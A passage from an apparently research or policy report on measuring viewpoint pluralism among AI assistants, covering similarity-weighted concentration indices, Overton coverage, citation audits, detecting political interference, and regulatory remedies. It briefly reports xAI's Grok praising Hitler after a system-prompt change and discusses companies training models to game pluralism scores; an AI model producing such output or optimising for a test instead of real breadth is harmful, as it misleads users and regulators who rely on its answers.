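| Similarity between assistants | The same answers, placed on a common scale | Whoever ran the test of default stances |
| Overton coverage | Answers, and a list of the reasonable positions on each question | Anyone can collect the answers, but nobody has an agreed list |
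| Steerability | Answers to requests for each viewpoint, and how often users make such requests | Anyone can collect the answers, but only the companies know how often users ask |
| Diversity of cited sources | Links and names in answers, licensing deals, visits to publishers | Anyone can collect citations; publishers and AI companies have the rest |
| Change after a new owner or political pressure | Dated answers from before and after, and a record of changes to the model | Whoever saved old answers, and the companies |

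Dragomir sorts data about automated answers into three tiers, based on how much of it regulators can observe. They can already observe which assistants people use, which sources the answers cite, which publishers have licences and how much traffic publishers receive. They can partly observe ownership, partnerships, and which products depend on whose models and cloud computing. They can hardly observe full training datasets, internal alignment work or confidential contracts. He wants regulators to start with what they can see now and build disclosure rules for the rest. He argues that they waited with social media until the market had become hard to change.

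Dragomir based the framework partly on interviews with sixteen European regulatory experts. He also wrote plans for using it in seven countries, including Germany, Brazil and India, but did not collect the data. The framework covers sources in much more detail than opinions. It places alignment in the least observable tier, although the results of alignment are easy to observe. A regulator who never sees how OpenAI trained ChatGPT can still ask it about the death penalty a thousand times, and Dragomir recommends repeated testing of this kind.

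### Attention on public questions

An assistant's attention share should cover questions about public affairs, not recipes and homework. Surveys give a rough starting point. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 34% of people used a standalone AI system each week, up from 18% a year earlier, and 22% used ChatGPT. These figures don't show what people asked or what else they read, both of which Prat's method requires.

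The companies' logs would show what people asked. Anthropic has already counted how many conversations with Claude touch on politics. If every company published the same count for each country, and included the products that other businesses run on its models, regulators could easily calculate attention shares. They would still need surveys to find out who relies on a single source.

They would also have to decide whether to count assistants alone or together with newspapers and television. Suppose assistants get a tenth of the public's attention to public affairs, and one assistant gets 60% of that tenth, or 6% of the total. Under Prat's formula, its media power would be 1, the maximum, if assistants were counted alone, and about 0.06 if all media were counted together. The lower figure is the better guide to its power over opinion today, while the higher one shows how much power it could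 have if people used only assistants.

### A fixed bank of issues

Researchers can test default stances without the companies' help, but one answer to one question proves little. The AI Information Map, from the Media and Journalism Research Center, is a good model for large-scale tests, although it studies sources rather than opinions. For its Hungarian edition, the Center put 20 questions to the free versions of ten assistants in Hungarian and English. It reworded each question about 8,000 times, so that no single wording could decide the result, and sent the requests from 30 internet addresses inside and outside the country.

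This produced about 320,000 answers, but the detailed figures come from 400 that researchers coded, 40 for each assistant. A test of stances would be limited in the same way, because someone has to judge every answer. Companies' models could judge them, but those models have their own slants.

Coders could score each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). They would need separate codes for refusals and for answers that survey the debate, since a firmly centrist position and a balanced survey would otherwise both score 0. Ho and Quinn's model, which placed newspapers and judges on the same scale, could help compare assistants that refuse different questions.

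A measure of similarity has to compare assistants issue by issue. Suppose one assistant scores −4 on taxes and +4 on policing, while another scores +4 on taxes and −4 on policing. Both average 0, but they disagree on both issues. On a scale 20 points long, they are 8 points apart on each issue, so a simple similarity score would be 1 − 8/20, or 0.6.

### Weighting concentration by similarity

Biologists have had the same trouble as competition authorities. Conventional indices rate a community of six barnacle species as no less diverse than one of six dramatically different species, as Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, point out. The two mathematicians proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. Applied to assistants, the simplest one is:

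Similarity-weighted concentration = sum over all pairs of (share × share × similarity)

Effective number = 1 ÷ similarity-weighted concentration

The pairs include each assistant with itself, at a similarity of 1. Each pair of different assistants counts twice, once in each order. If different assistants have nothing in common, their similarity is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary HHI. If we pick two of the public's questions at random, the weighted concentration is the average similarity between the assistants that answered them.

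Suppose three hypothetical assistants have shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. Pairing each assistant with itself and multiplying the shares gives 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, which is the HHI, and the effective number is 2.25. The products for pairs of different assistants add up to 0.555 before weighting. If each of these pairs has a similarity of 0.9, the weighted concentration is 0.445 + 0.9 × 0.555, or about 0.94, and the effective number falls to 1.06.

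| Effective number | Ignoring similarity | Similarity 0.3 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies (60%, 25%, 15%) | 2.25 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Largest company split in half (30%, 30%, 25%, 15%) | 3.77 | 2.06 | 1.08 |

If a competition authority split the largest company, the plain number would rise from 2.25 to 3.77, but the public would gain almost no variety if the assistants had a similarity of 0.9. The rise from 1.64 to 2.06 in the middle column assumes that the two halves immediately differ from each other as much as they differ from their rivals. If they kept the same model, their similarity would be 1 and the number would stay at 1.64.

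The weakest part of the calculation is the step from distance to similarity. Suppose all three assistants are 20 points apart on a 100-point scale. If similarity reaches 0 only at a distance of 100, their similarity is 0.8 and the effective number is 1.12. If it reaches 0 at a distance of 40, their similarity is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.38. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no standard way to choose, but reply that diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Leinster adds that ignoring similarity is also a choice. The HHI treats two assistants with identical answers as having nothing in common, which is much harder to defend than a similarity of 0.8 or 0.5.

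Because of this freedom, the number is more useful for comparing countries or years on the same scale than as a threshold. It would also help to test each assistant twice and compare the results. If the same assistant's two rounds have a similarity of only 0.92, then a similarity of 0.9 between rivals means they are almost indistinguishable.

The effective number can also rise when an assistant gets worse. In the invented market with a similarity of 0.9, if the smallest company rebuilt its assistant around conspiracy theories and it no longer resembled the others at all, the number would rise from 1.06 to 1.40. Three assistants that all survey every debate fairly, on the other hand, will be very similar, so their effective number will be low.

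Counting positions instead of assistants deals with the second problem. Leinster and Cobbold's formula works for any unit, so a regulator could apply it to the share of public attention that each position gets across all answers. In the earlier example, the one company with five positions then scores 5, and the three companies that agree score 1. The count of positions describes what people read today, while the count of assistants is still useful for judging how much would change if one company rewrote its defaults.

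Anyone designing the measure must also choose how much weight to give small assistants. If a newcomer with 1% of attention disagreed completely with the other three, the effective number would rise only from 1.06 to 1.08. Another measure in Leinster and Cobbold's family, which gives far more weight to rare species (here, small assistants), would rise from 1.06 to 2.06. The lower figure is a better guide to what most people read, while the higher one shows that a dissenting assistant exists. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the whole range of measures and warn against relying on any single number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies their formula to AI-generated pictures of places, but not to opinions.

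### How many positions one answer contains

Overton coverage is the share of the reasonable positions on a question that a single answer sets out. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, calculate it by comparing an answer with a list of reference perspectives:

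Coverage = perspectives on the list that the answer contains ÷ all perspectives on the list

A program compares the meaning of every point in the answer with every perspective on the list. It pairs a point with a perspective only if the two are similar enough and each is the other's closest match. It then removes both from the comparison, so an answer can't score twice by making the same argument in different words.

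The score depends heavily on the list of positions. OpenAI's model answer on taxing the wealthy covers the broad case for it and the economic case against it, but not the libertarian or egalitarian arguments. With those four positions on the list, its coverage is 50%. If the list split the first two into revenue, ability to pay, weaker investment and capital flight, the same answer would cover four out of six, or 67%.

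Fu and colleagues drew on a collection of social situations with perspectives that a machine wrote and people reviewed. Where a situation had fewer than five distinct perspectives, they used a language model to add more. A view that language models tend to overlook could therefore be missing from both the list and the answers without anyone noticing.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, took their list of perspectives from what people had written. They grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews of a book into clusters of similar remarks, then checked which clusters appeared in reviews by language models. Some models covered nearly the full range, but they gave the rarer perspectives much less space than human reviewers did. These findings may not hold for political arguments, and the models are old, but the method would work on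 letters to newspapers or submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The resulting list would share the biases of those sources, since people who write to parliament are not typical of the public.

Majer and colleagues distinguish coverage from proportion. An answer that gives equal space to a view held by 60% of the public and one held by 2% has good coverage but poor proportion. The Model Spec's instruction to consider how widely people accept a position leans towards proportion. For a pluralism measure, coverage is probably the better choice, because proportional space would leave new parties and small religious communities with a few words each. But a regulator should also record how much space each position gets, or an assistant could get a perfect score while giving each position it disfavours only a dismissive line.

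### Views available on request

Researchers could measure steerability by asking an assistant to argue for every position on the list and having people who hold each position judge the result. Anthropic's paired requests do part of this, but a model grades the responses and each topic has only two sides. Researchers could also check whether the assistant returns to its default a few messages later.

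A high steerability score is little evidence of what most users read. If 3 users in 100 ask for another view, even a perfect score reflects only what those 3 read. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found a large gap between what models provide by default and what they provide on request. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 140 Canadian news articles, with web search switched on. The models named a Canadian source in the text of only 28% of their answers. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the figure ranged from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. They used Claude throughout the study while also testing it, so another team should repeat the work, but the coding alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

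### Which sources the answers cite

Most existing work looks at citations. By August 2026, the Media and Journalism Research Center had published the AI Information Map for Romania, Spain and Hungary, three of the ten countries planned for the first phase. It had not yet published the map for Germany, Britain, Serbia, Brazil, India, the Philippines or South Africa.

| | Romania | Spain | Hungary |
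|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited source | European Commission, 4% | *El País*, 4.9% | EU institutions, 4.7% |
| Share of the top three | about 11% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

These shares pool ten assistants as if each had the same number of users, so they may overstate diversity. In Hungary, ChatGPT took 16.2% of its citations from EU institutions and another 14.5% from the news agency Reuters. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT accounts for 81% of sessions. If that share also holds in Hungary, and if every assistant gives the same number of citations per session, EU institutions supply at least 13% of the citations Hungarians see, rather than the pooled 4.7%. An index should weight each assistant's sources by that assistant's attention share before adding them up.

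The language of the question matters as much as the choice of assistant. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the Center asked in Hungarian and 3.7% when it asked the same questions in English. Someone in Brussels preparing a briefing on Hungary in English would see very little work by the reporters who cover the country every day.

Some of the figures for single assistants seem to rest on very few citations. In Romania, each of ChatGPT's six leading sources had exactly 7.1% of its citations, which is what one mention in fourteen would give. Counting outlets can also overstate an assistant's pluralism. The assistant from the French company Mistral named 518 outlets in its answers about Hungary, compared with ChatGPT's 138, but it gave a web address for only 12% of its sources, while ChatGPT gave one for every source.

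For *Revealed* (2026), the think tank IPPR tested four AI tools in Britain with 100 news queries and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, and the *Daily Mail* and the BBC in none. Google's AI summaries used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary, but Google's Gemini never used it, so two products from the same owner can give users quite different sources.

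A count of citations also doesn't show why an outlet is missing. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, while the *Guardian* has licensed its own. Dragomir therefore proposes combining an audit with a confidential yearly survey of publishers. Auditors would put the same questions to the main assistants at regular intervals, in every major national language, on subjects such as courts, elections and public spending. They would record what kinds of sources appear, whether these include local media, and whether the links work. Publishers would report whether they have a licence, whether they block AI companies' crawlers and how many readers arrive from assistants. The regulator would publish totals without revealing the terms of any contract.

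Assistants also rely on different sources in different countries. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* describes a German study of 675 queries in which ChatGPT relied mainly on journalism, while Claude and Gemini relied more on government and civil society. In Hungary, ChatGPT relied more on institutions than any other assistant did. The studies used different questions, which may explain some of the difference, but a score from one country can't represent the others.

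Finally, a citation adds to pluralism only if the source supports the answer. Journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (2025) assessed more than 3,000 answers from four assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that content licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citation.

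### Before and after a new owner or a threat

To detect political interference, a regulator needs answers from before it happened. Companies withdraw old models, so nobody can go back later and ask them. A regulator also needs other assistants for comparison, just as Martin and McCrain compared Sinclair's new stations with their local competitors:

Estimated effect = change in the assistant's stance − average change in its rivals' stances

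Suppose an assistant scores −6 before a takeover and +2 three months afterwards, while its rivals move from −5 to −4 because events have changed the debate. The assistant has moved 8 points to the right and its rivals 1, so the estimated effect of the takeover is 7 points to the right. The comparison fails if the rivals are under the same pressure. Missouri's attorney general wrote to four companies at once, and if all four had given in, their assistants would have moved together and the estimate would have been close to zero.

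Musk changed Grok in public, so outsiders knew when to test it. If a company quietly softened an answer about a president, outsiders could not detect the change unless somebody had been asking the assistant the same question every week. No published study appears to have tracked an assistant's answers before and after its company was sold or faced a political threat, using other assistants as a control.

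An assistant's stance can also be out of date without anyone having interfered with it, and a measure that looks only for sudden changes would not detect this. In Hungary, an April 2026 election ended sixteen years of government by Viktor Orbán's party, and the new government has since restructured public broadcasting. All ten assistants in the AI Information Map had warned users about the public broadcaster, and many of their warnings described the Orbán years, even in answers the Center collected after the election.

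### Who picks the issues?

The choice of issues can decide the result. Suppose the three invented assistants have a similarity of 0.9 on economic issues and 0.3 on cultural ones. A bank with 15 economic and 5 cultural issues gives an effective number of 1.16, and a bank with 5 economic and 15 cultural issues gives 1.44 for the same assistants.

If a government chose which issues the measure covered, it could pick those on which it wanted assistants to sound different. Dragomir warns that officials could use even a measure of source diversity to pressure independent media or to favour friendly outlets as "trusted sources". He calls for an independent body, published methods, a right of appeal and no official list of approved media, and these conditions look like a minimum.

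The bank could instead come from questions that users ask. This would reflect how people use assistants, but the companies hold the logs, and people rarely ask about issues they have never heard of. Voting guides and parliamentary votes are public, but they omit whatever the main parties prefer not to discuss. A sensible compromise would be to let parties, civic groups and researchers nominate issues, draw several banks from the nominations at random, and publish the result for each. The argument over individual issues hardly matters if the effective number stays near 1.1 in every draw, but if it varies widely, one number can't describe the market.

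### Facts, values and the reference point

When assistants give similar answers on matters of fact, that is usually a good sign. If every assistant correctly reports the unemployment rate, no viewpoint is lost. A pluralism measure should leave out such questions, because including them would make accurate assistants look like a threat to pluralism. A separate test should check accuracy. The AI Information Map also separates the two.

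Many political questions combine factual and moral questions. Whether a country should admit fewer immigrants, for example, depends partly on how immigration affects wages and partly on what the country owes to foreigners. One way to separate the two is to ask whether people who agreed on all the evidence could still reasonably disagree. They could disagree about what the country owes to foreigners, but mostly not about the effect on wages, though economists may dispute the evidence itself.

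This test still leaves someone to decide which positions are reasonable. Whether slavery is wrong is a question of values, but no sensible regulator would mark an assistant down for omitting the case in favour. A regulator could use polls to help decide, for example by including every position that at least 5% of the public holds, but some popular positions depend on plain falsehoods. The range of acceptable views also changes over time. A list of acceptable views on marriage from 1980 might well have left out same-sex marriage, and an assistant that scored full marks against it would have helped to keep the idea out of public debate. The list should therefore allow positions that have few supporters but serious arguments, and there should be a public process for adding them.

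Measuring how similar assistants are to each other requires no neutral point, but judging their sources requires a standard of comparison. IPPR objects to the BBC's absence because the BBC is Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, which implies that citations should roughly follow audiences. That standard would favour outlets that are already large. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used ordinary search results as the standard and found that AI answers cited state-controlled media at mostly similar rates. This is a fair way to test whether assistants have made things worse, but it would treat any narrowness in search results as normal.

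In Hungary, nearly all the assistants' warnings concerned outlets close to the Orbán government or other right-wing sites. The Center says its data can't show whether this reflects the Hungarian media or the models' assumptions about them. The warnings would count as biased under a standard that requires equal treatment of left and right, but might be justified under one based on each outlet's record. Users could seldom check whether they were justified, because only about one warning in six came with any evidence.

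### Training to the test

Once a pluralism score matters, companies will train their models to raise it. Fu and colleagues openly trained small models this way, rewarding them for Overton coverage. One model's average score on an automated coverage test rose from 16.6 to 46.7. Asking the same model for several perspectives, without this training, raised its score only to 27.2.

A company that wanted broader answers could therefore probably get them cheaply. The trained models also did well on a separate benchmark, so they had learned more than how to pass the test. But the researchers also rewarded a particular format, in which each line names a perspective and then explains it. A company chasing the score could fill its answers with labelled viewpoints that users skip.

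Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for companies to game the results, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The Media and Journalism Research Center promises to publish its prompts so that others can repeat its work, while Dragomir would let regulators withhold test questions if publishing them would make gaming easier. Regulators could do both by using new questions each year and publishing them after the test. They could also send the questions from ordinary accounts, in thousands of wordings, so that companies can't easily recognise a test.

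A regulator could check whether a company had trained its assistant for the test by publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half secret. If the assistant covers 90% of the listed positions on the public questions and 55% on equally difficult secret ones, the regulator should rely on the 55% figure.

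## Which remedies could follow from such a measure?

A regulator that knew each assistant's attention share and how similar their answers were could do anything from leaving the companies alone to ordering them to change those answers. The milder remedies leave most default stances as they are, while the stronger ones give officials more power over political speech. A hostile government could use that power as the FCC used the equal-time rule against *The View*.

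### Leaving it to the market

Doing nothing is easier to defend here than it was with newspaper monopolies. Users can switch assistants easily, and Claude's share of website visits grew fivefold in a year. Americans also gave higher ratings to answers they considered unslanted, so a company whose answers seem slanted to half its customers has a reason to change its product.

But users can only punish a slant they notice, and they may prefer flattery to balance. Stucke thinks advertising makes this worse, because it pays companies to hold people's attention. He cites a 2022 experiment with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and clicked on fewer advertisements. A social network that cleaned up its feed would therefore lose money. Nobody has shown that the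 same is true of assistants, but the companies that make them are starting to face the same incentive. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that, weeks before ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI announced that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe.

A hands-off policy gives officials no new power to abuse, but it leaves them with the power they already have. Missouri's attorney general, for example, did not need a pluralism law to write to four companies about a ranking of presidents.

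### Publishing the instructions and the changes

Governments could require companies to publish their behaviour documents and system prompts, along with a dated record of every change. Outsiders would then know when to repeat their tests, though the requirement would not directly change any answers.

xAI provides some evidence. After Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, the company started publishing its system prompts. In July, outsiders could see that it had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the line. Publication didn't prevent the episode, but it gave journalists a likely cause almost immediately. They would have learned much less if xAI had changed Grok's training instead, so a useful record would also have to cover training meant to affect political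 answers.

Seipp argues that transparency isn't enough to protect people's freedom to form opinions, partly because people need some knowledge of AI to use it. Few people who ask an AI assistant about a wealth tax will read the *Model Spec* first, but researchers, journalists and rival companies will read it, and that may be enough to detect changes.

The main risk is that officials search the documents for sentences to punish, and companies respond by writing vaguely.

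### Audits and Article 40

The Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest services. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that the published reports compare companies' conduct with the risks that the law lists, but don't establish whether users are safe. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, and its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can criticise the company that pays it, but the company can carry on as before until the Commission acts.

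Auditors of child protection also have guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which most companies now use as a benchmark. Without similar guidelines for pluralism, OpenAI and its auditor would largely have to decide for themselves what counts as a narrow range of answers.

Article 40 of the Act lets outsiders do their own research using company data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. For any other data, a national regulator must first vet the researchers and then request the data on their behalf. OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Ireland, so most requests about ChatGPT will probably end up with the Irish regulator once the duties apply in January 2027.

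The second route could supply data that a pluralism measure lacks, such as how many political questions users ask ChatGPT in each country. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) describes a talk in which the social scientist Katrin Weller said that researchers have also asked for the results of companies' internal experiments, in which different users get different versions of a product. If OpenAI had tested two ways of answering questions about immigration, the results would show what it knew about the effects of its defaults.

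So far the vetting has been slow. According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, in October 2025. Although two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, the application was refused about 80 working days later for failing on five of seven points. Among other things, the team hadn't proved that it was sufficiently independent of commercial interests or that it could keep the data secure.

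In early September Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism. In the middle of that month, Bruns wrote that regulators had not yet approved any applications for such access. The two accounts conflict, and AlgorithmWatch may only have applied for access.

Even an approved team may not get the data it wants. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and that companies take it to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets of a kind they have defined in advance. A company could reply that it has never counted political questions and so has no such data to hand over.

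Strict vetting helps protect people who tell assistants about their politics, health and marriages, because a careless research team could expose them. A government could also try to find out who had been asking about protests. Most of a pluralism measure would need only totals by country and topic, which carry far less risk than the conversations themselves.

### Choice screens and the right to customise

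Regulators could make it easier for people to switch to a different assistant, without changing the assistants themselves. Europe has tried this with browsers and search engines, using choice screens that ask people to select a product instead of accepting the one already installed.

Microsoft agreed in 2009 to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. It then left the screen out of an update for over a year, which affected about 15 million users and led to a €561 million fine. Mozilla reported that daily downloads of its Firefox browser fell by 63% during that time and almost recovered once the screen returned. Some people will take an alternative when they see one, although Mozilla had an interest in the result and a download doesn't prove that anyone kept using the browser.

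The results for search engines vary much more. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared measures against Google's dominance on Android phones. Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, more than ten in Turkey and more than twenty in Russia. The measures differed, and Russia already had a popular rival, Yandex.

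In an experiment with American computer users, described in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that making Google users choose a search engine raised Microsoft Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. People often stay with a default because they don't think about it, and a list of names does little to change their minds about products they have never tried.

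A choice screen for assistants would therefore probably move few people unless it came with a trial. It would also add little diversity of viewpoint if the alternatives agree. Suppose a screen moved five percentage points from the largest assistant to the smallest in the invented market with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. The effective number of assistants would still be about 1.06 at a similarity of 0.9.

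From May 2027, Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act will give people the right to easily change the settings, including the defaults, of devices and interfaces that control access to media services that provide programmes. For example, someone whose smart speaker always plays the same station's news could switch it to another station. The right covers television and radio programmes but not written articles, and an assistant's own answer is probably not a media service.

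A government could go further and require assistants to let users set a preferred range of viewpoints or sources. Seipp cites research in which people highly valued control over news recommendations, but she doubts that a duty to offer options achieves much if the platforms decide what the options are. The company would still need a default for everyone who never opened the settings, and people who did might choose to hear only their own side.

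Choice screens can be abused, because whoever decides which products qualify, and in what order they appear, can favour friends. Since 2021 Russia has gone further and required sellers to preinstall approved Russian apps on new phones.

### Publicly funded models

Europe has also dealt with private power over opinion by paying for an alternative, public broadcasting. Switzerland has done something similar with Apertus, a language model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the model, its training data and its methods, and about 40% of the training text is in languages other than English. The developers trained it with a charter of Swiss values, such as neutrality and consensus, for contested questions.

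A public model adds an independent source whose origins anyone can inspect. It might help newsrooms more than it directly helps the public. In *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies*, van Drunen (2025) points out that a newspaper can keep the same owner and editors while AI tools from outside companies increasingly shape its editorial decisions. He considers the loss of control over the values in those tools the most pressing threat this dependence poses to media freedom, and finds that EU law doesn't adequately address its causes. Most newsrooms can't afford to develop their own tools, but they could adapt a public model. So could a small religious community whose ethics commercial models have learned little about.

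Apertus has far fewer users than ChatGPT, however, and a model that few people use does little for exposure diversity. Public broadcasters reached mass audiences because governments gave them stable funding for decades and, at first, protected them from competition. Keeping up with the best commercial models would cost far more than the grants that produced Apertus.

A government could abuse a public model by making its own views the default. Under Orbán, Hungary's public broadcaster promoted the government's views despite a legal duty of balance. Germany gives its public broadcasters some protection by having an independent commission recommend the licence fee. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court imposed an increase that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had blocked. A public model whose funding depended on an annual vote in parliament would lack this protection.

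### Competition as the main remedy

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) argues for competition, starting from the weaknesses of the existing rules. The AI Act mostly regulates models before release, and the Digital Services Act mostly deals with harmful content afterwards. Neither changes companies' incentives to build assistants the way they do. Rules about content also require somebody to define harm, which gives governments a chance to push their own agendas. If it were easy to start a rival company, no single assistant's slant would matter so much, and officials would not have to judge any answers.

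Kuenzler and Schmid would extend the EU's Digital Markets Act to language models. The Act imposes duties on the largest companies, called "gatekeepers", which may not favour their own products over competitors' and must in some cases share data. Kuenzler and Schmid want the extension to add to the existing rules rather than replace them, and they want users to have a say in how companies choose data, train models and evaluate answers.

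Stucke makes a similar argument for the United States, where he thinks the courts are too slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, won in 2024, and got a decision on remedies in 2025 that both sides have appealed. The department had asked the judge to let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI products while staying in its search results. The judge refused, saying no publisher had testified. He also gave qualified rivals only a single snapshot of data from Google's search index, which is of limited use for answering questions about this week's news.

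Stucke wants states to pass versions of two bills that failed in Congress. One would stop Google from giving its own assistant better search results than it gives to rivals. The other would stop Google from owning both the dominant search engine and an assistant that depends on it.

Adding companies does not necessarily add viewpoints. Splitting the largest company in the invented market added almost no diversity when the assistants gave similar answers. Some pro-competitive remedies could make assistants more alike, since rivals given access to Google's index would all draw on the same pages. Kuenzler and Schmid reply that models of similar accuracy can lean in different directions, and that competition isn't supposed to remove bias. Models could differ in this way, but *IssueBench* found very similar leanings in models from companies that already compete.

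Stucke doesn't think more competition is enough. As long as advertising rewards division, he expects new rivals to compete to be divisive. He would first limit advertising based on personal data, then use competition law. He also concedes that a monopolist can let its editorial quality decline without breaking US competition law.

Competition therefore protects better against a single owner who imposes a political line, as Sinclair did, than against a slant that all the companies share.

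Competition policy is also less neutral in practice than in theory. An agency with power over a merger can ask for editorial concessions that courts would not let it impose directly. In July 2025, the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised a range of political viewpoints and an ombudsman to handle complaints of bias at CBS. In February 2026, the FTC's chairman sent Apple a warning letter about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones.

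### Reforming concentration law around opinion power

The media plurality test probably doesn't cover a merger between two AI companies, and competition law can't fill that gap. In *Between the cracks*, Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024) criticise the test's narrow scope but don't think lawmakers should simply add technology companies to it, because platforms differ from the media in ways that would make the rules hard to apply.

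Seipp and colleagues want the law to focus on two sources of opinion power that ownership figures don't measure. One is control of infrastructure, such as the cloud computing and AI models that newsrooms rely on. The other is bargaining power. When OpenAI signs a deal with a publisher as large as Axel Springer, it may strengthen both companies and leave the local paper with nothing. They support a new body of law that would treat platforms as public infrastructure and impose duties before any harm occurs. First steps could include requiring fair negotiations and reviewing the contracts between newsrooms and technology companies. They also support public funding for local journalism, on conditions that ensure the money pays for reporting.

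This approach fits AI companies better than a limit on how many television channels someone may own, but nobody has said how much opinion power is too much, or how to add up influence over readers, newsrooms and cloud computing. KEK lost in court because it had stretched a law much more precise than these proposals. They would also protect sources more than viewpoints.

A pluralism measure could supply the missing trigger for a review. Germany's 30% limit on television audiences applies however a company gained its viewers. A reformed law could similarly require a review, with or without a merger, whenever one assistant's share of all attention to public affairs stayed above a set level. No assistant seems close to such a level yet.

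### A duty of balance

A duty of balance would require each assistant to present the main positions on a contested question. It is the only remedy that would directly change what most people read, because every other remedy lets the company decide how its assistant answers. Such a duty is technically feasible, since Fu and colleagues trained a model to cover far more perspectives.

British broadcasters must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", and in 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 over an hour-long programme in which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak answered an audience's questions largely unchallenged. Ofcom could watch that programme and hear the channel's defence, but it could not do the same for millions of private conversations with AI assistants. It would have to judge each assistant's average results on a set of test questions. Officials would then need an approved list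 of reasonable positions, which is dangerous for any government to have.

The duty could also backfire, as the fairness doctrine sometimes did, if assistants refused to answer or recited the same few bland positions. American courts would probably strike the duty down, but European courts might accept it for news if the penalties were mild.

German television law required large private channels to give independent producers at least 260 minutes of airtime a week, and the channels had no control over what those producers broadcast. A similar rule could require an AI assistant's maker to show a labelled answer from an outside organisation next to the assistant's own. Officials wouldn't edit anything, but they would help choose the organisations. In television, the channel Sat.1 fought some of the choices of producers in court.

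### Who would supervise the supervisors?

The regulator may become a bigger threat to pluralism than the companies. Seipp and colleagues point to Hungary's media law, which limited the independence of the country's media authorities. Parliament elected the members of the Media Council to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. The two-thirds requirement did not protect the council's independence, because Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament and filled every place. The council would have been harder to capture if its members had served staggered terms and if the opposition, courts and universities had each filled some of the places.

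In the EU, the Commission supervises the largest services and national authorities supervise the rest (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Kuenzler and Schmid note that many think giving this job to a political body puts free expression at risk. Yet Kuenzler and Schmid also want authorities to act on users' complaints with binding orders. A political party could exploit this process, as happened under the fairness doctrine.

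A supervisor needs to see usage totals, dated versions of models and the record of changes, but not who asked what. It should have no power to rule on individual answers, because those are what ministers are most likely to get angry about. These limits are easier to keep if the supervisor only measures and publishes.

| | Measures and publishes | Can order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a company that won't cooperate | Bad publicity, and evidence for courts, customers and rivals | Fines or a forced change |
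| Main weakness | Companies may ignore it | Companies may obey a biased order without a fight |
| How a government could abuse it | Choose issues that make a disliked company look bad | Demand answers that suit the government |
| How outsiders could respond | Recalculate the results from published data | Sue, if the company or its users are willing |

Publicity alone can lead companies to change their products. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini followed up an audit that found three companies' facial analysis systems often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. All three had since released new versions, with error rates for those women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Two companies that the first audit hadn't named did much worse on the same test. But everybody agreed that these were errors. A company that thinks its assistant is right about immigration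 may be proud of a bad score. Companies can also ignore an auditor, as Pornhub has for two years.

Even a body that only publishes needs one binding power, the power to make companies hand over data. The Commission, for example, fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and did not accept its plan to comply until July 2026. X then had another six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). An order to release usage figures can be just as binding as an order to change an assistant's answer, and a government has much less to gain from misusing it.
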